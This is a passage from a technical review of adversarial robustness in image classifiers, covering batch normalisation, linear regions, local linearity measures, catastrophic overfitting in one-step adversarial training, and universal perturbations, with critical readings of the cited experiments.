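A small example shows the distinction they test. The 2-by-2 image [[2, 2], [2, 2]] has rank 1 and singular values 4 and 0. Adding 0.5 to every pixel is a change of length 1 that stays in the image's singular subspace. It raises the first singular value to 5 and leaves the second at 0. Adding [[0.5, −0.5], [−0.5, 0.5]] is also a change of length 1, but it gives the image rank 2 and singular values 4 and 1.

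Soleymani and colleagues compared four kinds of random noise with equal energy, before clipping the pixels to the valid range:

- independent noise on each pixel, which strongly raised measures of the image's rank
- noise on the singular values only, which stays in the image's singular subspace
- a random offset for each column of pixels
- a random offset for each row of pixels

They tested small normalised networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), and a pretrained ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10. Noise on the singular values generally reduced accuracy, confidence and margins the least. In one case, it made a 5 look more like an 8 to a person, but the network still classified it correctly.

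Rank does not fully explain the pattern. Row and column offsets raise an image's rank by at most 1, and they often left the measures of rank unchanged or lowered them. Yet they were often about as disruptive as pixel noise. The results fit the looser claim that noise outside the image's singular subspace does more harm.

To test whether normalisation is responsible, Soleymani and colleagues trained matching networks without it on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The normalised networks often stayed accurate under weak noise, then lost accuracy abruptly as the noise grew, while the others usually declined more gradually. The difference was clearest on MNIST, for pixel noise and for both kinds of offset. Normalisation therefore seems to increase sensitivity to several kinds of noise, including kinds that barely change the rank. They did not train matching networks without normalisation on CIFAR-10.

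These experiments test only an analogy with the theorem. Batch normalisation rescales each channel, never the pixel columns of one image, so the proof depends on a different rank from that of an image. The theorem also does not cover the frozen statistics that a pretrained network uses in its normal test mode. Because all the noise was random, the results do not measure resistance to an attacker.

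### Modified normalisation layers

Awais and colleagues designed a replacement called RobustNorm, which divides by a power of the channel's range instead of its standard deviation:

y = (x − μ)/r^p.

Here r is the largest value in the batch minus the smallest, and p is usually 0.2. Such a small power makes the normalisation weak. Doubling all the inputs multiplies the outputs by 1.74, whereas batch normalisation with batch statistics would cancel the change.

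Under PGD, RobustNorm raised the accuracy of a 38-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 from 20.8% to 72.3%, but under the Carlini–Wagner attack accuracy rose only from 12.7% to 29.2%. The two attacks limit perturbations differently, but a gap this large suggests that PGD may have missed many adversarial examples. RobustNorm takes the range from the test batch, so its prediction for each image still depends on the other images in the batch.

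Ivolgina, Fletcher and Vemuri (2025), in *Admissibility of Stein Shrinkage for Batch Normalization*, kept the standard formula but changed how the layer estimates its statistics. Shrinkage estimators pull many noisy estimates towards a common value, which can reduce their total error. In this version, the channel means move towards zero and the variance of each channel becomes

n/(n + 1) · σ² + cV,

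where n is the number of values in the channel, V is the geometric mean of all the channels' variances, and c is at most about 4/n.

A 9-layer residual network with standard batch normalisation and batches of 32 had 0.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD with a stated limit of 0.03. Shrinking only the means raised accuracy to 19.6%, and shrinking the variances as well raised it to 27.5%. Ivolgina and colleagues suggest that the larger variance estimates help by lowering the layer's gain.

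The formula makes this unlikely. For a batch of 32 feature maps, each 32 by 32, n is 32,768, and a channel of typical variance loses less than 0.01% of its gain. Even with 4-by-4 maps, the loss is about 0.3%. Only channels with far lower variance than the others change much. In addition, most of the improvement came from shrinking the means, which does not directly affect the gain of a layer with frozen statistics.

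The attack was also weak. Its five steps of 1/255 could move a pixel by at most 0.02 from its starting value, less than the stated limit. The theory assumes that the perturbation is independent of the image and sub-Gaussian, meaning very large values are extremely rare. But a real attack depends on the image, and the random noise in the other experiments follows a Cauchy distribution, which has infinite variance and so is not sub-Gaussian. Ivolgina and colleagues did not include a network without normalisation, so their results do not show how much of the extra vulnerability is removed by shrinkage.

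## How far from an image the local linear model holds

The Jacobian predicts the effect of very small changes exactly, but an attack has to take a step long enough to change the class. Researchers can check in three ways whether the local linear model is still accurate at that distance, and the same network can do well on one check and badly on another.

### Three measures of local linearity

The mask distance is the distance from an image to the nearest input with a different activation mask. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, give a formula for it. Until some unit switches, the value z_j that enters each ReLU is an affine function of the input. It reaches zero on a hyperplane at distance |z_j|/‖∇z_j‖, where ∇z_j is its gradient with respect to the input. The mask distance is the smallest of these distances over all hidden units:

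min_j |z_j| / ‖∇z_j‖.

In the example network f(x) = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2), the hidden values at (2, 1) are 3 and 1, and both gradients have length 1.41. Dividing each value by its gradient length gives distances of 2.12 and 0.71 to the two hyperplanes. The mask distance is the smaller of the two, 0.71.

The prediction error compares the loss after a perturbation δ with the value that the gradient predicts:

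|L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ·∇L(x)|.

Li and Yu (2022), in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, use this measure with the fast gradient sign step as δ. The same formula works for a network's output. In the example network, a step of 2 along x2 moves the input from (2, 1) to (2, 3). The Jacobian (0, 2) predicts an output of 2 + 4 = 6, but the actual output is 5 because the second unit switches off halfway through the step.

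Gradient alignment is the cosine similarity between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a nearby point. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, average it over images and over random perturbations that change each pixel by at most ε. Benz and colleagues also used it to compare normalised networks. In the example network, the gradients at the two ends of the step are (0, 2) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart, so their cosine is also 0.71.

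The table applies all three measures to the example network and two functions of one variable.

| Function | Step | Mask distance | Prediction error | Gradient cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2) | (2, 1) to (2, 3) | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 |
| ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) | 0.1 to −0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) | −0.1 to 0.9 | 0.1 | 8.1 | 1 |

ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so it is linear even though its ReLU mask changes at zero. The slope of 10 ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), however, jumps from 1 to 10 at zero. The cosine between the gradients on either side of zero does not reflect this jump because it does not depend on their lengths.

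The full change in the gradient, including its length, does limit the prediction error. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, use the inequality

|f(x + δ) − f(x) − δ·∇f(x)| ≤ ‖δ‖ · max ‖∇f(x + v) − ∇f(x)‖,

where the maximum is over all v no longer than δ. For the example network's step of length 2, the limit is 2 · 1.41 = 2.83, and the actual error is 1.

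None of these numbers measures robustness, because a stable gradient can be large or small, as Lee and colleagues point out.

### How small linear regions are

Lee and colleagues computed the mask distance for 10,000 test images of handwritten digits in a four-layer fully connected network. The median was 0.0006 and the largest value 0.0091. No two images lay in the same linear region. They also measured perturbations by the sum of the absolute pixel changes, which gives the smallest change to a single pixel that switches a unit. The median of that change was 0.0053, or about one and a half gray levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

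Linear regions are much longer in other directions. Zhang and Wu (2020), in *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks*, searched the linear region around each of 1,000 MNIST test images for the points that the network would most confidently assign to each of the ten classes. In a fully connected network with three hidden layers, the farthest of these points was on average 26.35 away from the image. Pixel values ran from −1 to 1, so no two images could be more than 56 apart. The two papers used different networks, but their results suggest that a typical region is extremely thin in some directions and very long in others.

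A single region can also contain several classes. The average region around a test image contained points from 8.8 of the ten classes with a learning rate of 0.0001, but from only 1.1 with a rate of 0.001. These points can be very far from the image, so they are not adversarial examples.

The directions in which the region is thin limit guarantees, because the local linear model's distance to the decision boundary is valid only up to the region's edge. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) reports that the regions of normally trained networks are too small for meaningful guarantees. It proposes a training penalty that pushes both the region's edges and the decision boundary away from each training image.

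Lee and colleagues use a similar penalty. It shrinks the gradients of the hidden units and pushes the units' values at least 1 away from zero, which raises the ratio |z_j|/‖∇z_j‖. On MNIST, it increased the median mask distance from 0.0006 to 0.0092 with no loss of accuracy, and to 0.030 with a loss of one percentage point. In the second case, some images shared a region, including images of different digits that look alike, such as 1 and 7.

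The penalty had much less effect on an 18-layer residual network trained on photographs. Exact mask distances required too much computation for this network, so Lee and colleagues measured how much the gradient changed at random nearby images. The penalty reduced the median change by only 6%.

### Batch normalisation and training change the regions

Batch normalisation makes linear regions smaller. In Zhang and Wu's MNIST networks, it reduced the average distance to the farthest of the ten points from 26.35 to 14.90 at the higher learning rate, and from 23.81 to 7.61 at the lower one. In a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10, it reduced this distance from 27.08 to 20.85. The largest ball that fits inside a region also shrank.

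Since frozen normalisation folds into the weights, the difference must come from where training places the boundaries. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Time Batch Normalization Reshapes Local Partition Geometry in Piecewise-Affine Networks*, explain it with the normalisation formula. A normalised unit switches where γ(z − μ)/σ + β = 0, that is, where

z = μ − σβ/γ.

If β is 0.2γ, the unit switches 0.2 standard deviations from its batch mean, whatever the convolution's bias. Without normalisation, the bias can put the boundary anywhere, including far from all the data.

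Qi and colleagues trained networks on points in the plane, where they could count the regions exactly, inside a square centred on the data.

| Network and data | Regions without normalisation | Regions with normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hidden layer of 128 units, Gaussian data | 2,238 | 6,552 |
| 3 hidden layers of 128 units, Gaussian data | 29,351 | 161,100 |
| 3 hidden layers of 64 units, two crescents | 5,868 | 30,434 |
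| 5 hidden layers of 32 units, random points | 2,617 | 38,255 |

With one hidden layer, each unit's boundary is a straight line. The number of regions in the square is 1, plus the number of lines that cut the square, plus the number of pairs that cross inside it. Three lines that cut the square make seven regions if they all cross one another inside it, but only four if they cross outside it. In the one-layer network with 128 units, at most 128 of the 4,314 additional regions can come from additional lines, so the rest must come from crossings.

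Counting linear regions exactly is infeasible for images. For MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, Qi and colleagues instead measured how far each unit's boundary lay from the average input to its layer. Except at very small distances, the share of boundaries within a given distance was at least as large with normalisation as without it. This is only indirect evidence about the regions around real images, because the average of many images is not itself a real image. Qi and colleagues also do not prove the general claim that normalisation increases the expected number of regions.

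Long training can move region boundaries away from the training data, according to an observation by Zhu and colleagues cited in the survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023). Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, measured this with a quantity they call local complexity. They add a little random noise to every bias and calculate the expected amount of boundary per unit of volume around the data. A neuron adds most to this quantity when its value is close to its threshold and its gradient is large, which are also the conditions for a short mask distance.

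Patel and Montúfar trained a fully connected network with 200 units per layer on 1,000 MNIST images. Late in training, local complexity fell and robustness to attacks rose, as Humayun and colleagues had reported earlier in 2024. To explain the link, Patel and Montúfar proved that local complexity limits the average length of the network's gradient. The limit also depends on the Lipschitz constants of the later layers, which change during training, so they caution that the theorem may not fully explain the pattern. In their explanation, the robustness comes from shorter gradients, not from a more accurate linear model.

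### Why small regions can still give a nearly linear function

A step can cross hundreds of region boundaries and still have almost the effect the gradient predicts, because each crossing changes the gradient only slightly. In the example network, switching one unit turns the gradient by 45 degrees, but that network has only two units.

Consider instead a network with one hidden layer of a million units, no biases and independent random weights:

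f(x) = Σ u_i ReLU(w_i·x).

A 224-by-224 colour image x has d = 150,528 values. In random networks, an attack on it needs a step of about ‖x‖/√d, or 0.26% of the image's length. The mask distance, which is the distance to the nearest boundary, is about 800,000 times smaller than this step, so by that measure the linear model would seem useless.

The gradient is the sum of u_i w_i over the units that are on, about half a million of them. A step of this length in a direction unrelated to the weights switches each unit with probability 1/(π√d), or 0.08%, so about 820 units switch. When a share p of all units switches, the cosine between the old and new gradients is on average about 1 − p, here 0.999. The gradient changes by a fraction √(2p) of its length, here 4%.

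By the same reasoning, linearity fails when a large share of the units switches, or when the units that switch contribute most of the gradient, because the gradient then turns sharply.

Zhang and Wu found that neighbouring regions in trained networks usually have similar gradients. They moved up to 0.2 away from each MNIST test image, in random directions along which the linear model at that image predicts no change in the class scores. In each new region, they compared the gradient of the difference between the two highest scores with the gradient at the image. The cosine similarity was generally high, and batch normalisation lowered it slightly. Benz and colleagues also measured lower gradient similarity in normalised networks.

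### Theorems for random networks

An attacker's step follows the gradient, so its direction depends on the weights, and a proof has to cover every direction at once. Three theorems do this for networks with random weights, and they differ in how tightly they control the gradient.

Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, study fully connected ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. Their proof bounds the number of units a small perturbation can switch off. If the perturbation changes a layer's values by a vector of length s, it can switch off at most (s/c)² units whose values are at least c, because each of those values must change by at least c. With s = 3 and c = 1, the limit is nine such units, regardless of the layer's width.

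Most of the strongly active units therefore stay on, and the gradient still has substantial length after passing through random matrices of this shape. Moving continuously against the gradient changes the sign of the output within a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors. The proof does not show that the gradient keeps its direction, so the attack has to follow it along a path that may curve.

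Daniely and Schacham also trained networks with two to eight layers to separate odd from even digits, after scaling every image so that ‖x‖ = √d. For most of 1,000 images, gradient descent found an adversarial example within a few units of distance. The trained networks were thus vulnerable at roughly the distance the theorem gives for random networks.

Bartlett and colleagues proved a stronger result that does not require the layers to narrow. In a random ReLU network of fixed depth, the gradient changes by only a small fraction of its length throughout a ball much larger than the attack needs, and this fraction tends to zero as the layers get wider. A single step along the gradient is therefore enough for the attack. Because a ReLU network's gradient jumps wherever a unit switches on or off, the proof allows for a small change in the gradient however short the step, and shows that this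 change also shrinks with width.

Depth has to stay limited. Bartlett and colleagues also proved that a random ReLU network whose depth grows polynomially with the input dimension can be almost constant, which leaves nothing to attack. The width requirement is extreme too. The proof assumes that every layer has at least

(Cℓ log d_max)^(240ℓ)

units, times a factor for the desired probability, where ℓ is the number of hidden layers, d_max the largest width and C a constant. Even with one hidden layer and C = 1, that is over 10^200 units. The theorem therefore describes what happens as networks grow and gives no error estimate for a network of realistic size.

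For convolutional networks with smooth activation functions, Daniely and Mehalel's February 2026 proof bounds the change in the gradient by a product of three quantities. The first depends on the largest entries of the gradient and shrinks as the image grows. The second depends on the singular values of the convolutions, which they bound by splitting each random convolution into separate frequencies. The third is the change in the slopes of the activation functions. A small change in a unit's value changes the slope of a smooth function only slightly, but it can make a ReLU's slope jump from 0 to 1. Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that similar ideas would work for ReLU.

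All three theorems rely on independent random weights, and Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether networks stay nearly linear after training.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Training can destroy local linearity within a single epoch, one pass through the training images. The clearest case is adversarial training, which replaces training images with attacked versions. A strong attack takes many gradient steps to compute, so a one-step attack such as the fast gradient sign method is much faster. In Li and Yu's experiments, an epoch took 1.3 minutes with one-step attacks and 5.4 minutes with seven-step attacks. But a one-step attack is only guaranteed to find the worst allowed perturbation if the gradient is constant over all allowed perturbations. One-step adversarial training therefore depends on the local linear model at every update.

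Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 this way and let the attack change each pixel value by up to 8/255. For about 22 epochs, the training worked. Multi-step attacks raised the loss at most 5% more than one-step attacks did. Around epoch 23, the network collapsed:

| Test-set measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under multi-step attack | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under one-step attack | 43.5% | 86.7% |
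| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

This is called catastrophic overfitting. The network became much better at resisting the attack it trained on but lost all resistance to stronger ones. Training had changed the weights so that the gradient at an image no longer pointed towards the harmful perturbations nearby.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that starting the one-step attack from a random point helps because it shortens the average perturbation to roughly the length of an ordinary step of 7/255. Wong and colleagues had recommended the random start because they thought training would then cover a greater variety of perturbations. Shortening the ordinary step from 8/255 to 7/255 gave 45.4% accuracy under multi-step attack, about the same as the 45.6% for the random start. The full step gave 36.4%, even with training stopped early in all three cases to avoid the collapse. The random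 start failed for larger perturbations, with 0% accuracy at 10/255.

### One filter that breaks linearity

Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed that the collapse does not require a deep network by reproducing it in one with a single convolutional layer and only four filters, using perturbations of up to 10/255. After the collapse, one filter had become a variant of the Laplace filter, which subtracts a pixel's neighbours from a multiple of the pixel, as (−1, 2, −1) does in one dimension. This filter's weights, and those connecting it to the output, grew far larger than the others. When they set the filter to zero, gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71, about its value before the collapse.

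A Laplace filter gives almost no output in smooth parts of an image but amplifies noise. For independent noise on each pixel, the filter (−1, 2, −1) multiplies the noise's standard deviation by √6 ≈ 2.45. In the trained network, the filter's output plus its bias was mostly negative on clean images, so most of its units were off. Random noise of the allowed size switched nearly half of them on.

The effect on the gradient is easy to calculate when one filter dominates. If its units all have output weights of the same size, and the filter's patches of the image do not overlap, the gradient alignment is

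(units on in both images) / √(units on in the first × units on in the second).

If 2 of 100 units are on for the clean image, and 50 are on for the noisy one, including those 2, the cosine between the two on/off patterns is 2/√(2 · 50) = 0.2.

Many units switch here, and they carry most of the gradient, so both conditions for a sharp turn are met. This is unlikely when the weights are independent and random. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that a very wide one-layer convolutional network with random weights has a gradient alignment of at least 0.5, however large the perturbation, and close to 1 for small ones. Their ResNet-18 started at 0.85, which helps explain why one-step training works at first. In the ResNet-18, however, they could not trace the collapse to particular filters.

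### Is local linearity necessary for robustness?

If the loss of linearity causes the collapse, preserving linearity during training should prevent it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by adding a penalty called GradAlign, equal to one minus the gradient alignment, to the training loss. With this penalty, one-step training on CIFAR-10 did not collapse at perturbations of up to 16/255, though each run took about three times as long.

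Li and Yu's method, SEAT, penalises the prediction error instead. In ordinary one-step training, this error jumped at the moment of collapse, but it stayed negligible throughout training with TRADES, which uses multi-step attacks. The table shows their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255.

| Training method | Clean images | One-step attack | 50-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
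| One-step | 88.6% | 78.4% | 0.0% |
| One-step with random start | 78.0% | 50.8% | 45.1% |
| GradAlign | 79.5% | 52.9% | 46.8% |
| SEAT | 79.4% | 55.4% | 49.6% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.0% | 55.3% | 49.0% |

SEAT also uses a different loss to construct its attacks, so its lead over GradAlign may not come from the linearity penalty. Li and Yu's theoretical argument adds little, because their proof of a bound on the prediction error assumes that the first-order prediction is exact. The experiments are better evidence, since two penalties on different measures of linearity both prevented the collapse.

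One-step training does not always need such a penalty. On ImageNet, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse with perturbations of up to 2/255 or 4/255, and gradient alignment fell gradually. At 6/255, training with a random start collapsed after three epochs but ordinary one-step training did not, which is the reverse of the usual pattern on CIFAR-10. They could not repeat the ImageNet runs, so the difference at 6/255 may be due to chance.

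A network may also be robust without being locally linear. In *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting*, Sivashankar and Selvam (2022) trained a small five-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with one-step attacks of up to 16/255. The network's robustness kept rising after gradient alignment had fallen considerably, later declined, and then recovered while alignment was almost zero. With GradAlign, robustness never declined. They concluded that high local linearity is probably sufficient to prevent catastrophic overfitting but not necessary.

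This is plausible, because the cosine ignores the gradient's length. A network with very short gradients in unrelated directions would have an alignment near zero and still be hard to fool. The experiment supports the claim less strongly than this argument does, because it used one small network, 1,000 test images and a ten-step attack that follows the gradient. Such an attack works worst when gradients change direction quickly, so it may have overestimated robustness where alignment was lowest.

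## Tests of linear predictions on trained networks

A linear model of a network predicts which direction the output is most sensitive to, how much the output changes along it, and how long a step must be to change the class. Each prediction can be right while the others are wrong. In the example network f(x) = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2), suppose the class changes where the output reaches zero, and start from (1, 2). The global linear model, 2x2, correctly predicts that lowering x2 by 2 reaches this boundary, but it predicts that the output falls by 4 instead of 3. The local linear model has the correct slope at (1, 2) and leads to a boundary point 2.12 away, but another boundary point is only 2 away.

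Most experiments on trained networks test only the direction, by checking how many predictions change when a perturbation follows it.

### Universal perturbations from waves and from singular vectors

Tsuzuku and Sato tested the global linear model's prediction that convolutional networks are most sensitive to single Fourier waves. They added a wave of each frequency to a batch of images and recorded the fool ratio, the percentage of images whose predicted class changed. For each network and data set, they then attacked with the frequency that had the highest ratio. The attacker needs to see only the predicted classes, not the weights.

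The attack could change each pixel value by up to 10/255 on the two CIFAR data sets and 30/255 on the others. Each cell of the table gives the fool ratio for random noise within the same limit, followed by the ratio for the chosen wave.

| Data | LeNet | Wide residual network | VGG | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1%, 0.4% | 55.8%, 90.2% | 0.0%, 0.1% | 0.1%, 0.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5.4%, 12.5% | 11.4%, 48.1% | 8.3%, 83.7% | 12.6%, 56.9% |
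| SVHN | 3.1%, 64.9% | 5.2%, 90.8% | 0.0%, 0.0% | 4.6%, 50.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.0%, 63.3% | 8.1%, 82.3% | 6.8%, 72.2% | 5.4%, 50.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13.0%, 83.4% | 26.4%, 93.7% | 25.9%, 95.8% | 22.5%, 72.3% |

On CIFAR-10, the wave changed nine to thirteen times as many predictions as the noise. A wave's L2 norm is about 22% larger than that of uniform noise with the same largest value, which is far too small a difference to explain the gap.

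On MNIST, however, the wave had almost no effect on three of the four networks. Tsuzuku and Sato suspect that the digits are so uniform and easy to classify that networks learn to ignore such patterns. The fourth, the wide residual network, changed more than half of its predictions under random noise alone, so it was fragile in general. VGG's result on SVHN is hard to interpret, because a network that gave every image the same class would also score 0.0% on both tests.

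The MNIST results show that knowing the most sensitive direction is not enough to predict whether an attack will work. They do not refute the claim about directions, because a wave can be the most sensitive direction and still be too weak to overcome a large margin between the classes.

VGG's high ratio on CIFAR-100 casts doubt on Tsuzuku and Sato's suggestion that max-pooling makes LeNet and DenseNet more resistant. The Fashion-MNIST results also count against it, because the wave fooled DenseNet more often than the wide residual network. Tsuzuku and Sato did not train the same architecture with and without max-pooling, which would have been a better test.

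In one of two other controls, changing a single pixel by up to its full range altered almost no predictions. The comparison with the wave is fair for a 32-by-32 colour image, where the pixel change has a length of at most 1.7 and the wave has a length of about 1.5. On a 224-by-224 image with a limit of 20/255, the wave's length is about 22, so the single-pixel change is a much weaker attack.

The other control was a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU units. On most data sets, it was not especially sensitive to any frequency. The convolutional networks' sensitivity therefore seems to come from their architecture and not from image classification as such. But the fully connected network is piecewise affine too, so the comparison does not show that the convolutional networks behave like a single matrix.

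On ImageNet, Tsuzuku and Sato used the same wave for all images and all four architectures. With a limit of 10/255, it changed 34.6% of predictions for GoogLeNet, the lowest rate, and 49.7% for VGG16, the highest. With a limit of 20/255, the rates ranged from 62.3% to 76.3%.

The local linear model leads to similarly effective perturbations. In *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, Khrulkov and Oseledets stacked the Jacobians of one hidden layer at 64 images into a single tall matrix J. They then looked for the perturbation v that maximises

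‖Jv‖_q, with no entry of v larger than 1.

The q-norm raises the size of each output change to the power q, adds the results and takes the q-th root. With q = 2, this is the ordinary length. Most of the experiments used q = 10, which gives far more weight to the largest changes. A modified power method finds v without storing J, which would take about 30 terabytes for one layer of VGG-19.

The table compares fool ratios on ImageNet when each value can change by up to 10/255. The last row gives the ratios for perturbations that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues optimised directly to change predictions.

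| Perturbation | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| Single wave | 49.7% | 38.7% |
| Sign of the wave | 53.3% | 40.1% |
| Singular vector of a hidden layer | 52% | 44% |
| Optimised on many images | 64.8% | 49.7% |

The singular vectors come from separately trained networks, and Tsuzuku and Sato added batch normalisation to VGG-16, so differences of a few points mean little. Taking the sign replaces every value of the wave with the largest allowed change. This makes the perturbation 41% longer and adds new frequencies, so the result is not a single wave.

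The best singular vector for VGG-19 had a fool ratio of 60%, and with q = 5 the ratio rose to about 63%. A direction calculated from the Jacobians of only 16 images still reached 56%, so it worked on tens of thousands of other images. This fits the earlier argument that a network can have sensitive directions shared across images even if its Jacobian differs from image to image.

The VGG-19 vector also fooled VGG-16 on 60% of images and ResNet-50 on 47%, more than the vectors calculated from those networks' own Jacobians. So a network's own linear model did not always produce the most effective of the perturbations tested on it.

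Neither paper tested every step of the reasoning behind its attack. Tsuzuku and Sato chose the frequency by querying the real network rather than multiplying its matrices together, so they did not test whether the global linear model predicts the right frequency. Khrulkov and Oseledets chose the direction from the Jacobians but measured only how often the class changed, not whether the hidden layer changed by the predicted amount.

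### Predicted growth inside a network

A larger singular value does not guarantee a higher fool ratio. In VGG-16, Khrulkov and Oseledets found a singular value of 1,166 at one layer and 6,283 at a later one, but the corresponding perturbations fooled the network on 52% and 50% of images. Part of the difference in singular values may come from the scale and number of each layer's outputs, which do not necessarily affect the final class.

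They suggest that the values are more useful for comparing networks, because VGG-19 generally had the largest values and the highest fool ratio, followed by VGG-16 and ResNet-50. However, VGG-16 had larger values than VGG-19 in all four layers for which they give exact numbers for both networks. Three networks are also too few to establish a relationship between the values and the fool ratio.

Rothauge made a more direct comparison between predicted and actual changes. The networks were ResNet-56 and ResNet-110, trained on CIFAR-10. Each has three stages of residual units, which add a block's output to its input and then apply a ReLU. The Jacobian of such a unit is

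J = D(I + B),

where B is the Jacobian of the block and D is the mask of the final ReLU. If a perturbation reaches the unit with components α1, α2, … along its singular directions, the linear model predicts that it leaves with length

√(α1²σ1² + α2²σ2² + ⋯).

Suppose a unit has one singular value of 5 and the rest are 1. A perturbation of length 1 grows to a length of 1.11 if its component along the top singular direction is 0.1, and to 4.04 if that component is 0.8. The growth therefore depends on the perturbation's alignment with the singular directions as much as on the singular values.

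Rothauge followed random noise and fast-gradient-sign perturbations of the same length through ResNet-110 for ten images. Both mostly grew in the first two stages, the adversarial ones faster. In the third stage, the noise shrank, but the adversarial perturbations grew sharply in the last few units, even though these units had fewer singular values above 1 than earlier ones. The adversarial perturbations had turned towards the top singular direction of the final unit, but the random noise had not.

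The linear model gave a good estimate of how much the perturbation grew in each unit. This is evidence about magnitudes, but each estimate started from the actual perturbation reaching that unit, so errors could not accumulate as they would in a prediction made from the input image alone. For example, a model that overestimates growth by 5% at each of 54 units would be about 14 times too high at the end.

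Singular values are similar across images, as Rothauge also reports, but their directions can still differ. When the bright patch in the earlier four-pixel example moved, the layer kept the same singular values but its top direction turned by 53 degrees. Part of the similarity in singular values comes from the architecture. Many are close to 1 because the shortcut passes its input on unchanged, and multiplying the shortcut by another number moves this cluster to that number.

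### Why attacks line up with singular directions

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2020), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, explain the alignment by the way attacks compute δ. Suppose an attack searches for the δ that maximises the distance between a network's scores for the original and altered images. Within one linear region, this distance is ‖Jδ‖, and its gradient with respect to δ points along JᵀJδ. If the attack takes very large steps and shortens δ to the allowed length after each one, every step multiplies δ by JᵀJ and rescales it. This procedure is the power method, which turns δ towards the top singular direction.

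One step may not be enough to align δ with the top direction. Suppose the top direction has twice the gain of each of 100 others, and δ starts with equal components along all of them. Each step quadruples the top component relative to each of the others. The cosine similarity between δ and the top direction is 0.37 after one step and 0.99 after three. Roth and colleagues say this is why training against one-step attacks often fails to protect a network from attacks with many steps.

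Their Theorem 1 states that training against such an attack is equivalent to penalising the largest gain of the Jacobian at each training image. The equivalence is exact only if all allowed perturbations stay in one linear region and the attack's step size tends to infinity. The theorem also assumes that the attack maximises the distance between scores, whereas common attacks maximise the classification loss.

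Roth and colleagues trained a seven-layer convolutional network with batch normalisation on CIFAR-10. They calculated the Jacobian of its last hidden layer at 200 test images and compared its singular directions with perturbations from a ten-step attack. The perturbations aligned strongly with the top singular directions and less strongly with lower-ranked ones. They did not find this alignment in a network with random weights.

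This is good evidence that the local linear model identifies the directions that attacks use, but weaker evidence that those directions cause the misclassification, because a gradient-based attack will turn towards high-gain directions whenever the Jacobian is fairly stable. The same caution applies to the late alignment in ResNet-110, and Rothauge leaves open how much of that alignment depends on the attack method.

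Roth and colleagues also measured the error of the local linear model at increasing distances from each image:

‖h(x + δ) − h(x) − Jδ‖,

where h is the output of the last hidden layer. After adversarial training, the error stayed small up to the largest perturbation used in training, even in adversarial directions. After ordinary training, it was much larger, and the Jacobian's top singular value rose close to the image. Adversarial training also kept more of the activation mask unchanged around test images, but not around random points far from the data.

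Penalising the Jacobian's largest singular value at the training images had almost the same effects as adversarial training, including similar robustness. Both methods reduced the gain and made the network more linear, so the comparison does not show which change makes it robust. The experiments on catastrophic overfitting separate these two changes better, because robustness collapsed at the same time as the network became less linear.

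A third method penalised the largest singular value of each weight matrix, a factor in the product bound. It had almost no effect on the Jacobian's singular values and gave little extra robustness. Roth and colleagues argue that a limit that applies to all possible inputs mainly restricts the network in parts of the input space that contain no images. Batch normalisation may also have weakened the penalty's effect, because it can cancel a reduction in the size of the weights.

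### Linear behaviour around recognised objects

Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015), in *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, tested superposition directly. If a network is linear, f(x + δ) − f(x) equals f(δ), so passing the perturbation through the network by itself should give the change in the score. They tested AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG on ImageNet, with the final softmax layer removed, and found no relationship between the two quantities.

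The test is too strict, because biases make even an affine network fail it. Comparing the change in output with f(δ) − f(0) would have corrected for this. A ReLU network could still fail the corrected test, since a faint perturbation on its own produces a different activation mask than a photograph with the perturbation added.

Luo and colleagues then tested linearity near each image. They found the smallest perturbation that changed the predicted class and recorded the correct class's score for the original image and for the image with twice this perturbation. They drew a straight line between the two scores and used its midpoint to predict the score for the image with the perturbation applied once. The error was orders of magnitude smaller than when they used f(δ) as the prediction.

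This second test is lenient because the line uses the network's actual scores at both ends, whereas a Jacobian predicts the change from one end only. For example, if the score falls by 1 at the halfway point and 1.8 at the end, the line predicts a fall of 0.9 halfway, an error of 10%. If the initial slope is 1.1 per half of the perturbation, the Jacobian predicts a fall of 2.2 at the end, an error of 22%. In the curves they plot, the score did change more slowly as the perturbation grew, which they attribute to more ReLU units switching off.

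The position of the perturbation also affected accuracy. Luo and colleagues computed a perturbation for the whole image, then kept only the part inside a box around the labelled object or only the part outside it. The part inside the box lowered accuracy almost as much as the full perturbation. Accuracy was about 40 percentage points higher with only the part outside the box.

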